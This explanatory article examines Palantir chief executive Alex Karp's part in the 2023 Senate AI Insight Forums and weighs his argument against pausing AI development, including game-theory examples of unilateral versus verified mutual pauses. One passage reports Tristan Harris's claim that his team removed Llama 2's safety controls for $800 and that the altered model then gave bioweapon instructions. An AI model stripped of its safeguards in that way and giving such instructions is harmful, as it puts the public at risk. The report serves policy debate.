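# Alex Karp at the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forum

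## What was the September 2023 forum, and why was Karp invited?

Alex Karp is a co-founder and the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. On 13 September 2023 he was one of 22 guests at the first AI Insight Forum, a closed-door meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, held for the US Senate. Schumer and three colleagues held nine such forums between September and December. Karp returned for the ninth, on national security, on 6 December. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* for that meeting, Karp (2023) argued that the United States could not pause its work on AI while rival states carried on, and that it should put more AI into its armed forces.

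### Palantir's business

Palantir started in 2003 with software for American intelligence agencies, which used it in counterterrorism investigations. Companies became customers later, and often had similar difficulties working with their data. By the end of 2023 Palantir had 497 customers and annual revenue of $2.2 billion, 55 per cent of it from governments, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report that listed American companies must file. Palantir's *Company Overview* from March 2023 lists government customers including the US Army, Air Force and Space Force, the departments of State and Homeland Security, and health agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

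Gotham is the product closest to the company's origins. Analysts use it to look for patterns across varied material, such as intercepted signals and informants' reports, and then pass what they find to the people who plan operations. Foundry gives an organisation one place to combine and analyse its data, and all of Palantir's commercial customers and several government ones use it. Apollo keeps the software up to date wherever a customer runs it. In 2023 Palantir added its Artificial Intelligence Platform, AIP, which connects large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to the data a customer already holds in Gotham or Foundry. Customers can choose among commercial and open-source models. Palantir's stake in AI was therefore mostly in putting models to use, much of it in government, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's business was training them.

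### A forum instead of a hearing

Congress normally informs itself through committee hearings, where members take turns questioning witnesses, usually in public. In June 2023 Schumer announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a plan for AI legislation, and said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not be enough (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, 2023). AI affects employment, elections, copyright and defence, so no single committee has charge of it. Schumer and his co-hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, gave that as a reason for the forums in their May 2024 policy roadmap. Another reason was time, and Schumer told the guests in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* that if Congress waited until AI had taken hold in society, it would have waited too long.

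His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Senate committees had already held at least ten hearings on AI that year, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Press Herald. The forums did not replace hearings. They were meant to give the committees, which would still write the bills, a starting point.

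The 22 guests sat at a long crescent-shaped table in the Kennedy Caucus Room, where senators had once held hearings on the *Titanic* and Watergate. Karp sat next to Elon Musk, Cecilia Kang reported for the *New York Times*. According to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a group discussion. The other senators listened. According to a schedule Axios obtained for *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), only the four hosts could ask questions, because the organisers wanted "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing."

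Published accounts differ on how long the meeting lasted and how many senators came, but the figures mostly fit together. Seddiq reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that the hosts had planned two three-hour sessions, with all 22 guests at the first. Reporters who wrote of a three-hour meeting, including Kang, were describing the morning session, which Schumer moderated. The *Post*'s six hours also include the afternoon session, when Rounds asked the questions after an hour's break, but it is unclear whether they include the break. Schumer spoke of "over 60 Senators" attending in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Miller reported more than 65, and the *Post* quoted Schumer's estimate as more than two-thirds of the Senate. Since the Senate has 100 members, a turnout of 67 or slightly more would be consistent with all three.

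### The guests, and Karp's place among them

The trade association CDIA compiled the names of the 22 from news accounts in CDIA's *Topics and Issues*. They fall into these groups:

| Group | Guests |
|---|---|
| Technology executives, present and former (12) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Bill Gates (formerly Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Alex Karp (Palantir), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Elon Musk (X and Tesla), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
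| Labour (3) | Liz Shuler (AFL-CIO), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) |
| Civil rights (2) | Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Researchers and critics of the industry (3) | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology), Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley) |
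| Trade associations (2) | Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association), Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association) |

The official attendance list in the Working Group's roadmap is longer, with 31 names. The nine additional people are colleagues of the principal guests, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. Schumer had asked guests who would miss the afternoon to send a senior deputy, so Sankar may have replaced Karp after lunch. The list does not show who attended each session.

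No public explanation of Karp's invitation has surfaced. The closest is Schumer's description of the whole guest list in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, where he promised "top voices in business, civil rights, defense, research, labor, the arts". Karp and Fanning most clearly fit the defence category. Schmidt may also fit, since he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security. All three returned in December for the forum on national security, which supports the view that the hosts wanted them for their knowledge of defence.

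The hosts were also already familiar with Palantir. In April, Palantir's Shyam Sankar had testified on military uses of AI before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on which Rounds was the senior Republican. *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (Sankar, 2023) describes a visit to Ukraine and the use of AI-powered software on the battlefield there. Any link between that testimony and the guest list is a guess.

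### What the guests disagreed about

Musk and Schmidt raised existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Musk was among the most vocal. In March, he had signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems. A person in the room told Kang that Musk said, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off."

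Raji, who studies errors and bias in AI systems, wanted the senators to look at harm that was already happening. She answered Musk by questioning the safety of self-driving cars, and named Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by his company, Tesla. Autopilot had come under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers. Musk did not respond, Kang's source said. Raji also objected to reading too much into test scores. She said that a good result for OpenAI's GPT-4 on the medical school entrance exam did not make the model fit for medical use, which would need its own evaluation.

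The sharpest exchange that reporters learned of was over open models, which a developer releases for anyone to download and alter. Zuckerberg, whose company had released its Llama 2 model this way in July, argued that openness widens access and helps smaller competitors. Harris said his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing Llama 2's safety controls, and that the altered model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet, according to two people whom the *Post* did not name. Neither Harris's example nor Zuckerberg's reply established how much easier a model makes it to find that information. Clark and Gates also raised concerns about the security of open models.

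Krishna opposed requiring developers to get a government licence, an idea some other companies favoured. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the underlying models, as its research director had told Seddiq before the meeting. The guests also disagreed about who should enforce any rules. Some wanted a new agency, and others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

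Competition with China caused less friction. Schumer had warned in his opening remarks that adversaries "like China" were investing heavily and that the United States could fall behind. American leadership was one of the themes that senators and guests mentioned afterwards, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*. Zuckerberg argued in his prepared remarks that American companies, working with their government, should set the standard. Karp's preoccupation with rival states was therefore close to how Schumer had framed the forum.

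### The show of hands

Schumer told reporters that when he asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, "every single person raised their hands," which would include Karp.

The show of hands was striking but settled little, because the question was so broad. Krishna could raise a hand for regulation and still oppose licences. Someone who wanted a new federal agency and someone who thought existing agencies sufficient could both answer yes. In its 2024 summary of the meeting, the Working Group described the agreement even more broadly, writing that government had an important role in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails", which also covers public funding for research. The same document offered recommendations to the committees rather than a single bill to vote on. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*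 (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes its poor reception.

The vote did at least put the executives on record against leaving everything to voluntary promises, and Palantir had made such promises only the day before. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), dated 12 September, Palantir appears with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Seven other companies had signed up in July. The signatories undertook to:

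- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, against theft, and let outsiders report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.

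The commitments were not binding and did not require any company to slow down. After the forum, Schumer cited them as a reason for legislation. He said some companies would keep to them, but "rogue companies" would not, and would drag the rest down to the lowest common denominator.

### The dispute over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, attended and left angry. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," she told reporters. She called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" and asked why the hosts had shut out the press. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had just proposed a licensing scheme for AI with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. He stayed away from the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023)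 reported that he also told the *New York Times* it was the "biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age."

Other critics objected more to the guest list than to the closed doors. More than 70 artists who work with generative AI wrote to Schumer because the hosts had invited none of them. The advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organisations included. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the attendees' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a gathering could represent the public. Even Delangue, an invited chief executive, wrote beforehand that the list might not be the most representative. Raji was less critical. She said the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be", and that the open question was whom the senators would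 listen to.

Schumer replied that he had invited critics from labour and civil society, and that privacy would keep the debate "unvarnished", with nobody tempted to "play to the press". He was partly right, since Raji challenged Musk directly and Harris challenged Zuckerberg, which guests can seldom do at a hearing, where senators question witnesses. But people in the room soon described both exchanges to reporters, so the privacy was limited. A wish for candour also does not explain why senators had to keep silent in a room without cameras. The better defence of that rule is that, with more than 60 senators present, even two minutes of questions from each would have taken up most of the morning.

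Schumer said later forums were likely to be public, but when the series ended in December, Miller was still describing it as private. According to her, what little outsiders knew about the September meeting came from official statements, guests' remarks to the press, and leaks.

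## What did Karp say in September, and how do we know?

Almost everything known about Karp's part in the September forum comes from Karp himself. Cecilia Kang quoted him in the *New York Times* that day, and he discussed the meeting on CNBC eight days later. These remarks are good evidence that someone in the room, very probably Karp, asked for government support for AI in defence. He probably also argued there against a pause in AI development, but no known account confirms this.

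No written statement by Karp for the September forum has been found. Some guests prepared remarks, including Pichai and Zuckerberg, whose remarks are quoted in CNBC's same-day report, carried by NBC Bay Area. Schumer's office gathered the participants' statements for the second forum, in October, on one page, *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but there seems to be no such page for the first.

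No other guest's account of Karp's contribution has surfaced either. Guests evidently felt free to repeat in public what they had said themselves. Harris and a colleague, Aza Raskin, did so in a podcast, Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), whose episode notes mention Musk, Nadella and Altman but not Karp. Maya Wiley discussed the meeting on CNN. But the attendee who described several other people's contributions for an early Associated Press report would speak only anonymously because of the forum's rules (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, 2023).

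### Support for AI in defence

In Kang's first-day report, Karp said one message delivered was that government should support AI in defence. He also spoke of "striking unanimity" on American leadership. This is the strongest evidence available, because Karp spoke on the record on the day of the meeting. A version the *Times* syndicated later lacks the passage, but newspapers routinely trim and update such stories, so the omission is no reason to doubt it.

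Karp's wording does not make clear who delivered the message. Fanning, who represented aerospace companies, and Schmidt could have made the same case. Schumer's remarks outside the room don't identify the speaker either. In the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT*, he credited Gates with the idea that AI could help feed the hungry, but said only that "some of the people in the room" had talked about strengthening national security and defence.

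Still, Schumer's account fits Karp's well. Schumer mentioned defence among the possible benefits of AI innovation, and said that such innovation would need government help. One guest had suggested $32 billion. More than one person, then, had raised defence, and Schumer took them to be arguing for public support. Miller and FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer's first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* also list national security among the topics.

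Defence probably came up in the morning. CNBC reported that Schumer said the afternoon group had discussed transparency, health care, job losses, who should regulate AI, and how to deal with deepfakes before the next election. His list did not include defence. The morning timing makes it more likely that Karp spoke about defence himself, since his deputy Sankar may have taken his place after lunch.

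The "striking unanimity" is harder to confirm. Senator Young came closest to supporting it. CNBC reported that he said everyone present wanted AI to reflect American values and not the Chinese Communist Party's. But a union leader or civil rights advocate could readily agree with that and still object to spending more on military AI. Young also tended to see agreement. In November, shortly before the seventh forum, he said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the guests had disagreed about the role of government and the protection of workers.

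Other accounts of the meeting describe a consensus on regulation rather than on American leadership. Schumer listed three points of agreement: government had to play a role in regulating AI, help both with innovation and with limiting the harm, and find a balance between the two. Musk spoke of an "overwhelming consensus" that there should be some regulation. Axios (2023) likewise reported that companies, labour groups and advocates agreed on the need to regulate. American leadership does appear in Miller's summary, which mentions repeated emphasis on innovation that would help the country's economy and geopolitical standing, though this falls short of unanimity.

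Schumer took a show of hands on regulation, but no account mentions one on American leadership. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, so many may not have mentioned American leadership at all, and Karp could have taken their silence for agreement.

Karp declared agreement in December before any discussion had taken place. In his written statement for that meeting, he said the forum was "convening in agreement on its most basic principles", by which he meant that America must work towards a future with more AI in it. Matthew Biggs, a union president, then objected at the meeting to spending billions of taxpayers' dollars on "something that we're not even sure about", as he told Miller. The "unanimity" of September is therefore best read as Karp's impression that nobody had spoken against American leadership, and it is weak evidence that all 22 guests wanted more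 AI in the armed forces.

### The conversation with Musk

Karp said most about the forum on CNBC on 21 September, the date given in Benzinga's *Live On CNBC, Palantir Technologies CEO Alex Karp Weighs In* (2023). He described what he had said to Musk, who sat next to him, and placed himself in a "third camp" in the debate about AI. People in this camp accept that AI is dangerous, but think that America's adversaries will build it if America does not. The other two camps are presumably those who would hold AI back because it is dangerous and those who see little danger in it.

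He declined to disclose Musk's side of the conversation. He also praised the privacy of the meeting and claimed to say the same things in private as in public.

Eckert (2023) reported the interview for the financial news service Benzinga in *'Freak Show' Palantir CEO Alex Karp, Tesla CEO Elon Musk Share Concerns*. According to Eckert, Karp called on technology companies to work with the government, wanted more investment in AI, and stressed that Russia and China must not end up with better AI tools.

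The interview is a reliable guide to Karp's opinions, since he made all of these points again in December, when he urged "fellow tech leaders" who were wary of working with the government to reconsider. It is weaker evidence of what he said in the room than his remarks to the *Times*. He was speaking eight days later, and it is unclear from Eckert's report how much of this Karp had told Musk or the senators and how much he was adding for a television audience, which included investors. Benzinga first covered the interview in an alert for stock traders, and rated its likely effect on Palantir's stock as neutral.

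The only known account of Karp's conversation with Musk is Karp's own, and it covers only what he himself said, so "exchange" is too strong a word for what is known. By contrast, a third person heard Raji challenge Musk and described it to Kang. Karp and Musk may have spoken in front of the senators during the group discussion that followed the opening remarks, or quietly as neighbours at the table. Eckert wrote that they had discussed the future of AI and its risks at the closed-door meeting, which would fit either possibility. On leaving, Musk called the meeting "a very civilized discussion" and thanked Schumer, but CNBC's report from that day includes no comment from him about Karp.

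Eckert's headline, which says Musk and Karp "share concerns" about the risks of AI to humanity, is only half right. Both called AI dangerous. According to Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, Musk told the senators that AI was a double-edged sword that could do a great deal of good but could also destroy civilisation. In March he had treated that danger as a reason to pause, whereas Karp thought it was a reason for America to stay ahead.

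### Did Karp argue against a pause in the room?

Only one known report from the day of the forum connects Karp with the idea of a pause. *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) is a one-paragraph briefing for the Canadian business publication The Logic. Hemmadi noted that Musk had signed the March letter calling for a pause, and continued: "Karp said any halt lets unspecified 'adversaries' get ahead."

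Hemmadi did not state where or when Karp said this, so we can't assume he said it to Musk at the forum. The briefing describes several guests' views on AI without separating what they said at the forum from what they had said before, and Musk's half of the comparison was already six months old.

Karp's half could easily have been old as well. In a June interview with the BBC, he had warned about adversaries in very similar words. Benzinga (2023) also reported his view that if the United States did not wield dangerous AI, its adversaries would. In July he wrote in the *New York Times* that worries about AI were "not unjustified" but that its development should not stop. *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (Meyer, 2023) discussed that article at the time. Hemmadi may have had any of these in mind. The briefing credits the *Times* for its news of the meeting,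 and the two remarks by Karp that Kang reported are about defence and American leadership.

There are nevertheless good reasons to think that Karp did argue against a pause in the room:

- He had been making the argument in public all summer, and he told CNBC that he said the same things in private.
- The "third camp" already contains most of it. If adversaries will build dangerous AI whatever America does, an American halt would not remove the danger.
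- In December he told the same four hosts that "we cannot pause our efforts". He called that meeting an extension of "our previous dialogue", and was honoured to share his perspective "once again".

The last of these is suggestive, but a man can share his perspective twice without making the same points both times.

The best reason to doubt that Karp spoke against a pause is that nobody seems to have proposed one at the forum. Schumer's account of the meeting mentions "doomsday scenarios" but no call for a halt, and Miller's list of topics does not include one either. Even Musk talked about regulation when he came out. Karp had three minutes for his opening remarks and a case to make for military AI, so he may not have used any of that time to discuss a pause. On balance, he probably said something against one, either to the whole room or to Musk, but this rests on what he said before and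 after the forum.

### Karp in the press coverage

Most reporters paid Karp little attention. CNBC's same-day report lists him among ten technology executives, then quotes Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises* opens with five chief executives, none of them Karp, and sums up the day as Zuckerberg and Musk playing "good cop, doomsday cop" for the press. Edgerton's report for Bloomberg leads with Musk's warning. FedScoop's headline is about the 2024 election and federal regulators.

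The disagreements that made the news did not involve Karp either. The Japan Times reported the disputes over open-source AI and self-driving cars. The anonymous attendee who spoke to Jalonick and O'Brien described what several guests said and reported broad support for independent assessments of AI systems, but did not mention Karp.

A Getty picture shows Karp arriving outside the Kennedy Caucus Room. Fox News later used it to illustrate an article about his support for Donald Trump.

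Karp may have said more than was reported. The Associated Press's source described what only four of the 22 guests had said, though the other 18 also had a turn to speak. Reporters waited outside the closed room and depended on what people chose to tell them, which was mostly who had clashed with whom. A call for American leadership in AI was unlikely to start an argument, since the senators' host had opened the meeting with a warning about China. Palantir was also small by the standards of this meeting. The Japan Times counted the chief executives of five of the ten biggest American companies among the guests, and with Musk and Zuckerberg there, Karp was unlikely to be the focus of the coverage.

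## Why did Karp oppose a pause, and does the argument hold?

Karp opposed a pause because he expected rival states to keep developing AI whatever the United States did. That is a strong reason for one country not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a verifiable halt by all the main developers, which is closer to what the pause letter proposed.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signed by Musk and others, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit the results.

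Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue during the pause and that companies could go on using systems already on the market. Palantir's AI business consisted mostly of connecting existing models to customers' data, so the company could have continued most of it.

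The staff also suggested that the pause could cover every training run above some threshold of total computation, which they wrote most researchers regard as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. The letter asked governments to track large pools of computing power, which would help check compliance. But the institute did not explain in either document who would inspect whom.

It is also unclear who counted as a key actor. The staff wrote that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, which suggests the leading labs but does not settle whether any Chinese labs were included. The signatories did not say which governments should step in if the labs failed to act. If Washington had imposed a moratorium by itself, it would have been the unilateral pause that Karp objected to.

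The institute's staff replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first point is weak, because the letter asked for *at least* six months and the staff conceded that the governance measures they wanted would take longer. Resuming after six months would have left much of that work unfinished, while waiting for it would have given rivals outside the agreement more time.

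### Karp's case in 2023

In June, Karp told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that only people with "no products" wanted a pause, according to the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*. He thought the West held important commercial and military advantages in AI and should not give them up. He argued that slowing down would not stop the race, because other countries, "especially our adversaries", could not accept the West keeping its advantage. He considered it a very bad strategy to study the matter while others won in business and on the battlefield.

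The remark about products was wrong for some signatories. Fortune (2023) had reported in March that they included Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI lab Conjecture, and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Karp (2023) made the argument more fully on 25 July in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a *New York Times* essay that compared the choice over AI with the one the makers of the atomic bomb had faced. He described a choice between reining in or halting the most advanced AI and allowing freer experimentation with a technology that could shape this century's politics as nuclear arms had shaped the last century's. He wrote that the call for a halt was "misguided" because adversaries "will proceed" without stopping to hold "theatrical debates" about technology with military uses.

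Karp also distrusted the people calling for a pause. He complained that the Silicon Valley elites who had spent years presenting software as humanity's salvation were now telling everyone to pause vital research. He suspected that some of them doubted the public could weigh the risks for itself.

Karp's essay did support some restraint. He wanted regulation and technical barriers to limit how far AI could connect itself to power grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks, and he wanted people to keep the machines subordinate. This is a substantial concession to the signatories, who also wanted safety rules. But they wanted the rules written before anyone trained larger models, whereas Karp wanted the work to continue in the meantime.

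Karp's comparison with the bomb supports his argument less than he seems to have thought. He ended with the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, urging quick action on nuclear weapons. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but it turned out to be nowhere near one. Their fear was reasonable in 1939, but it shows how easily people in a race can overestimate a rival. *AI's Oppenheimer moment?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, instead criticises Karp for avoiding any deep reflection on accountability.

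By the December forum, Karp had shortened the argument to one sentence in his written statement. He wrote that pausing was impossible, and also unwise because America's adversaries did not have the same misgivings about AI.

Karp made two separate claims, that a pause would be unwise and that it would be impossible, and he defended only the first. He wrote that adversaries were determined to dominate AI, which bears on whether a pause would be wise. To support the claim that a pause was impossible, he only asserted that the age of AI had arrived and there was "no turning back". If he meant that no one could stop AI everywhere, he may have been right. But the United States could have halted its largest training runs, since only a few companies were able to do them and Congress could have passed a law.

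Karp gave another reason to continue in the same statement. He told the senators that, "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", AI could greatly improve the armed forces, and that the country should therefore seize its advantage. By this reasoning, America should continue even if its rivals stopped. He didn't develop the point, and almost everything else he said in 2023 about a pause depends on competition with those rivals.

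### The argument, step by step

Karp never set out his reasoning formally. Put together from the interview, the essay and the statement, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous, but it gives whoever leads in it a large military and commercial advantage.
2. America's adversaries will go on developing it even if America stops.
3. If they go on while America stops, America will lose its lead.
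4. Dangerous AI is worse in the adversaries' hands than in America's.
5. Therefore America should not stop.

Karp and the signatories agree that AI is dangerous, which put him in the "third camp" he described on CNBC, but they seem to have different dangers in mind. In the essay, he mentioned a commentator's prediction that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth, and wrote that "concerns such as these" were not unjustified. He then turned, without explaining why, to the risks that software can help deploy lethal weapons and that weapons might be combined with increasingly autonomous AI.

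This matters a good deal for step 4. If the main danger is what people will do with AI, someone who trusts Washington more than Beijing has good reason to want Washington ahead. The developer's nationality counts for much less if the main danger is that nobody will be able to control the most powerful systems, which is the danger the institute's staff had in mind when they wrote that nobody wins.

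How quickly America would lose its lead (step 3) depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead, and Karp estimated neither. He also tended to write as though a pause would stop military work in general, but under the letter's proposal the armed forces could still have used the models they already had.

The prediction that adversaries will carry on (step 2) is plausible, but Karp mostly asserted it. Meyer noted in July 2023 that if China's progress in military AI was as energetic as the argument implied, "the knockout evidence isn't public". According to the BBC's report on Karp's interview, China was already drawing up rules for its AI companies, including a proposal that they tell users whenever an algorithm was in use. This is weak evidence against the prediction. It shows that Beijing was willing to accept some limits, but a government that restrains its companies in this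 way may still refuse to slow its military research.

More importantly, step 2 is about what adversaries would do if America stopped alone. They might act differently if America offered to stop on condition that they did too.

### A two-country example

The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. In this example, America and one rival each choose whether to pause or continue. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for America.

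| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **America continues** | 4 | 1 |

In the strongest version of Karp's argument, America does better by continuing whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, America gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, America gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing.

But if the rival values the outcomes in the same way, it will also continue, and both countries will end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country has chosen sensibly in its own interest, but both would gain from an agreement they could enforce.

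The 4 for leading alone also deserves a second look. If AI is as dangerous as Karp grants, a country that races ahead by itself may be building something unsafe, and its lead is worth less. Lower that 4 to 2 and leave the other numbers alone. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. Then:

- pausing is worth 3*p* on average;
- continuing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which comes to 1 + *p*.

If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, America can expect 3*p* from pausing and 1 + *p* from continuing, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than one half. At 80 per cent, pausing yields 2.4 and continuing yields 1.8. At 20 per cent, the figures are 0.6 and 1.2, so America should continue.

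Verification can help even with the original numbers. Suppose both countries have agreed to pause, and each will resume as soon as it catches the other cheating. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3. A country that cheats gets 4 if it is not caught and 1 if it is, because both are then racing again. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds one third. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to catch up, which is difficult when a lead of months may matter.

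Karp's argument is strong against a unilateral pause, because if the rival is certain to continue, America does better by continuing with either set of numbers. The argument is incomplete against a verified mutual pause. To complete it, Karp would have to show either that leading alone is worth more than stopping together or that nobody could detect cheating in time, and he showed neither in 2023.

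Mutual pauses also have serious advocates. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* endorses a pause on large training runs through a multilateral agreement centred on countries and international corporations. On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

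### Objections and replies

Karp had a financial interest in whether there was a pause. Meyer warned readers about self-interest among people who call for closer ties between the armed forces and the technology industry. He made the same point about Eric Schmidt, who had also denounced calls for a pause, arguing that it would only benefit China. Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in Rebellion Defense, a military AI company with Air Force contracts.

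Karp disclosed in the essay that Palantir had "a stake in this debate", and that its customers used its software for work such as selecting targets. He added that the interests of the company and the country were fundamentally aligned. No doubt he believed this, but a seller of military software would probably believe it whether or not it was true.

Karp had made a similar charge himself. When he said that only people with no products wanted a pause, he presumably meant that they hoped to hold back competitors. If a commercial motive is enough to discredit their call to stop, it also discredits a call to continue from a company that sells military AI. Neither accusation has any bearing on what China would do. It is sensible to ask a witness with a commercial stake for more evidence, and Karp offered little.

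A different objection is that expecting a race can help to cause one. Karp came close to admitting this when he told the BBC that adversaries could not let the West keep its advantage. If so, an American effort to stay ahead is one reason they keep going. In the second version of the example, the better choice depends on *p*, and each side's estimate of *p* depends on what the other says and does. When leaders on both sides declare that the other will never stop, both estimates fall, and continuing becomes the better choice for each. Staff at the Future of Life Institute saw a similar problem among the labs. They thought the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve.

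Karp could reply that China and Russia have their own reasons for wanting military AI, and would pursue it even if American executives never mentioned a race. This is probably true, and it limits the objection to the claim that talk of a race may worsen a rivalry that already exists.

The most serious difficulty with a mutual pause is verification. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals, with inspections, while remaining adversaries, so hostility alone doesn't rule out an agreement. But training runs are harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data centre may look much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. A threshold based on computing power would also need regular revision, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Governments will be less willing to admit foreign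 inspectors the more military value they see in AI.

Some opponents of a pause also argue that chips would keep improving during it, so that when it ended, many more people could afford to train dangerous models, and progress might come in a sudden jump. Unlike Karp's argument, this one applies even if every country stops. Advocates of a pause can answer it by proposing to limit chip production as well, but that would require a much bigger agreement between governments.

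Karp's essay suggests one way his view might be compatible with a mutual pause. He wrote that the ability to use force, combined with a credible threat to use it, is often the foundation of effective negotiation, and he quoted the economist Thomas Schelling on the bargaining power that comes from the power to hurt. A country with a lead in AI has something to trade, so America could stay ahead for now and offer to stop if its rivals agreed to inspections. Karp didn't propose this, and using a lead as leverage might instead prompt a rival to work harder, but his argument against stopping unilaterally doesn't rule it out.

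### Karp's position in 2026

In a March 2026 interview with the technology talk show TBPN, Karp still described AI as dangerous, but he now stressed the danger to jobs, especially white-collar ones. He treated war-fighting as the main justification for the technology. In his view, the United States and China were the only powers that mattered, and the world order would be decided by "us or them". He added that he did not want to hurt China and simply thought America should win.

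This makes the rivalry even more important to his case than it was in 2023. If competition with China is the main justification for a technology that will put many people out of work, a verified agreement with China would remove much of that justification. Karp did not draw that conclusion, and his December 2023 remark that America should press on regardless of its adversaries suggests he might resist it.

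*Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path* (Moriarty, 2026) reported Karp's view, from a July interview, that Europe had "regulated itself out of business" and that the Trump administration should not follow it. Karp was discussing regulation, and a person can oppose heavy regulation while favouring a temporary halt, or the reverse. According to the summary of *Palantir CEO Alex Karp* (2026), another July interview, with Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, Karp called AI a "natural resource" with harmful side effects and thought that politics rather than technology would determine the race between America and China.

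The idea of slowing down returned in September with very different supporters. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk then backed him, according to Tech Times UK's *Palantir CEO Asks 'How Can They Tell Me Not to Wear a* (2026). Whatever their motives, all three men run companies that already have products.

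When CNBC asked Karp on 17 September where he stood on the new safety warnings, he talked about his clients' data. He said his clients were "livid" because they believed AI models were absorbing their business methods and passing them on to competitors. They also thought, he said, that the government would have to nationalise the AI companies, because otherwise every one of his clients would sue. In the remarks Tech Times UK quoted, he neither supported nor rejected a slowdown.

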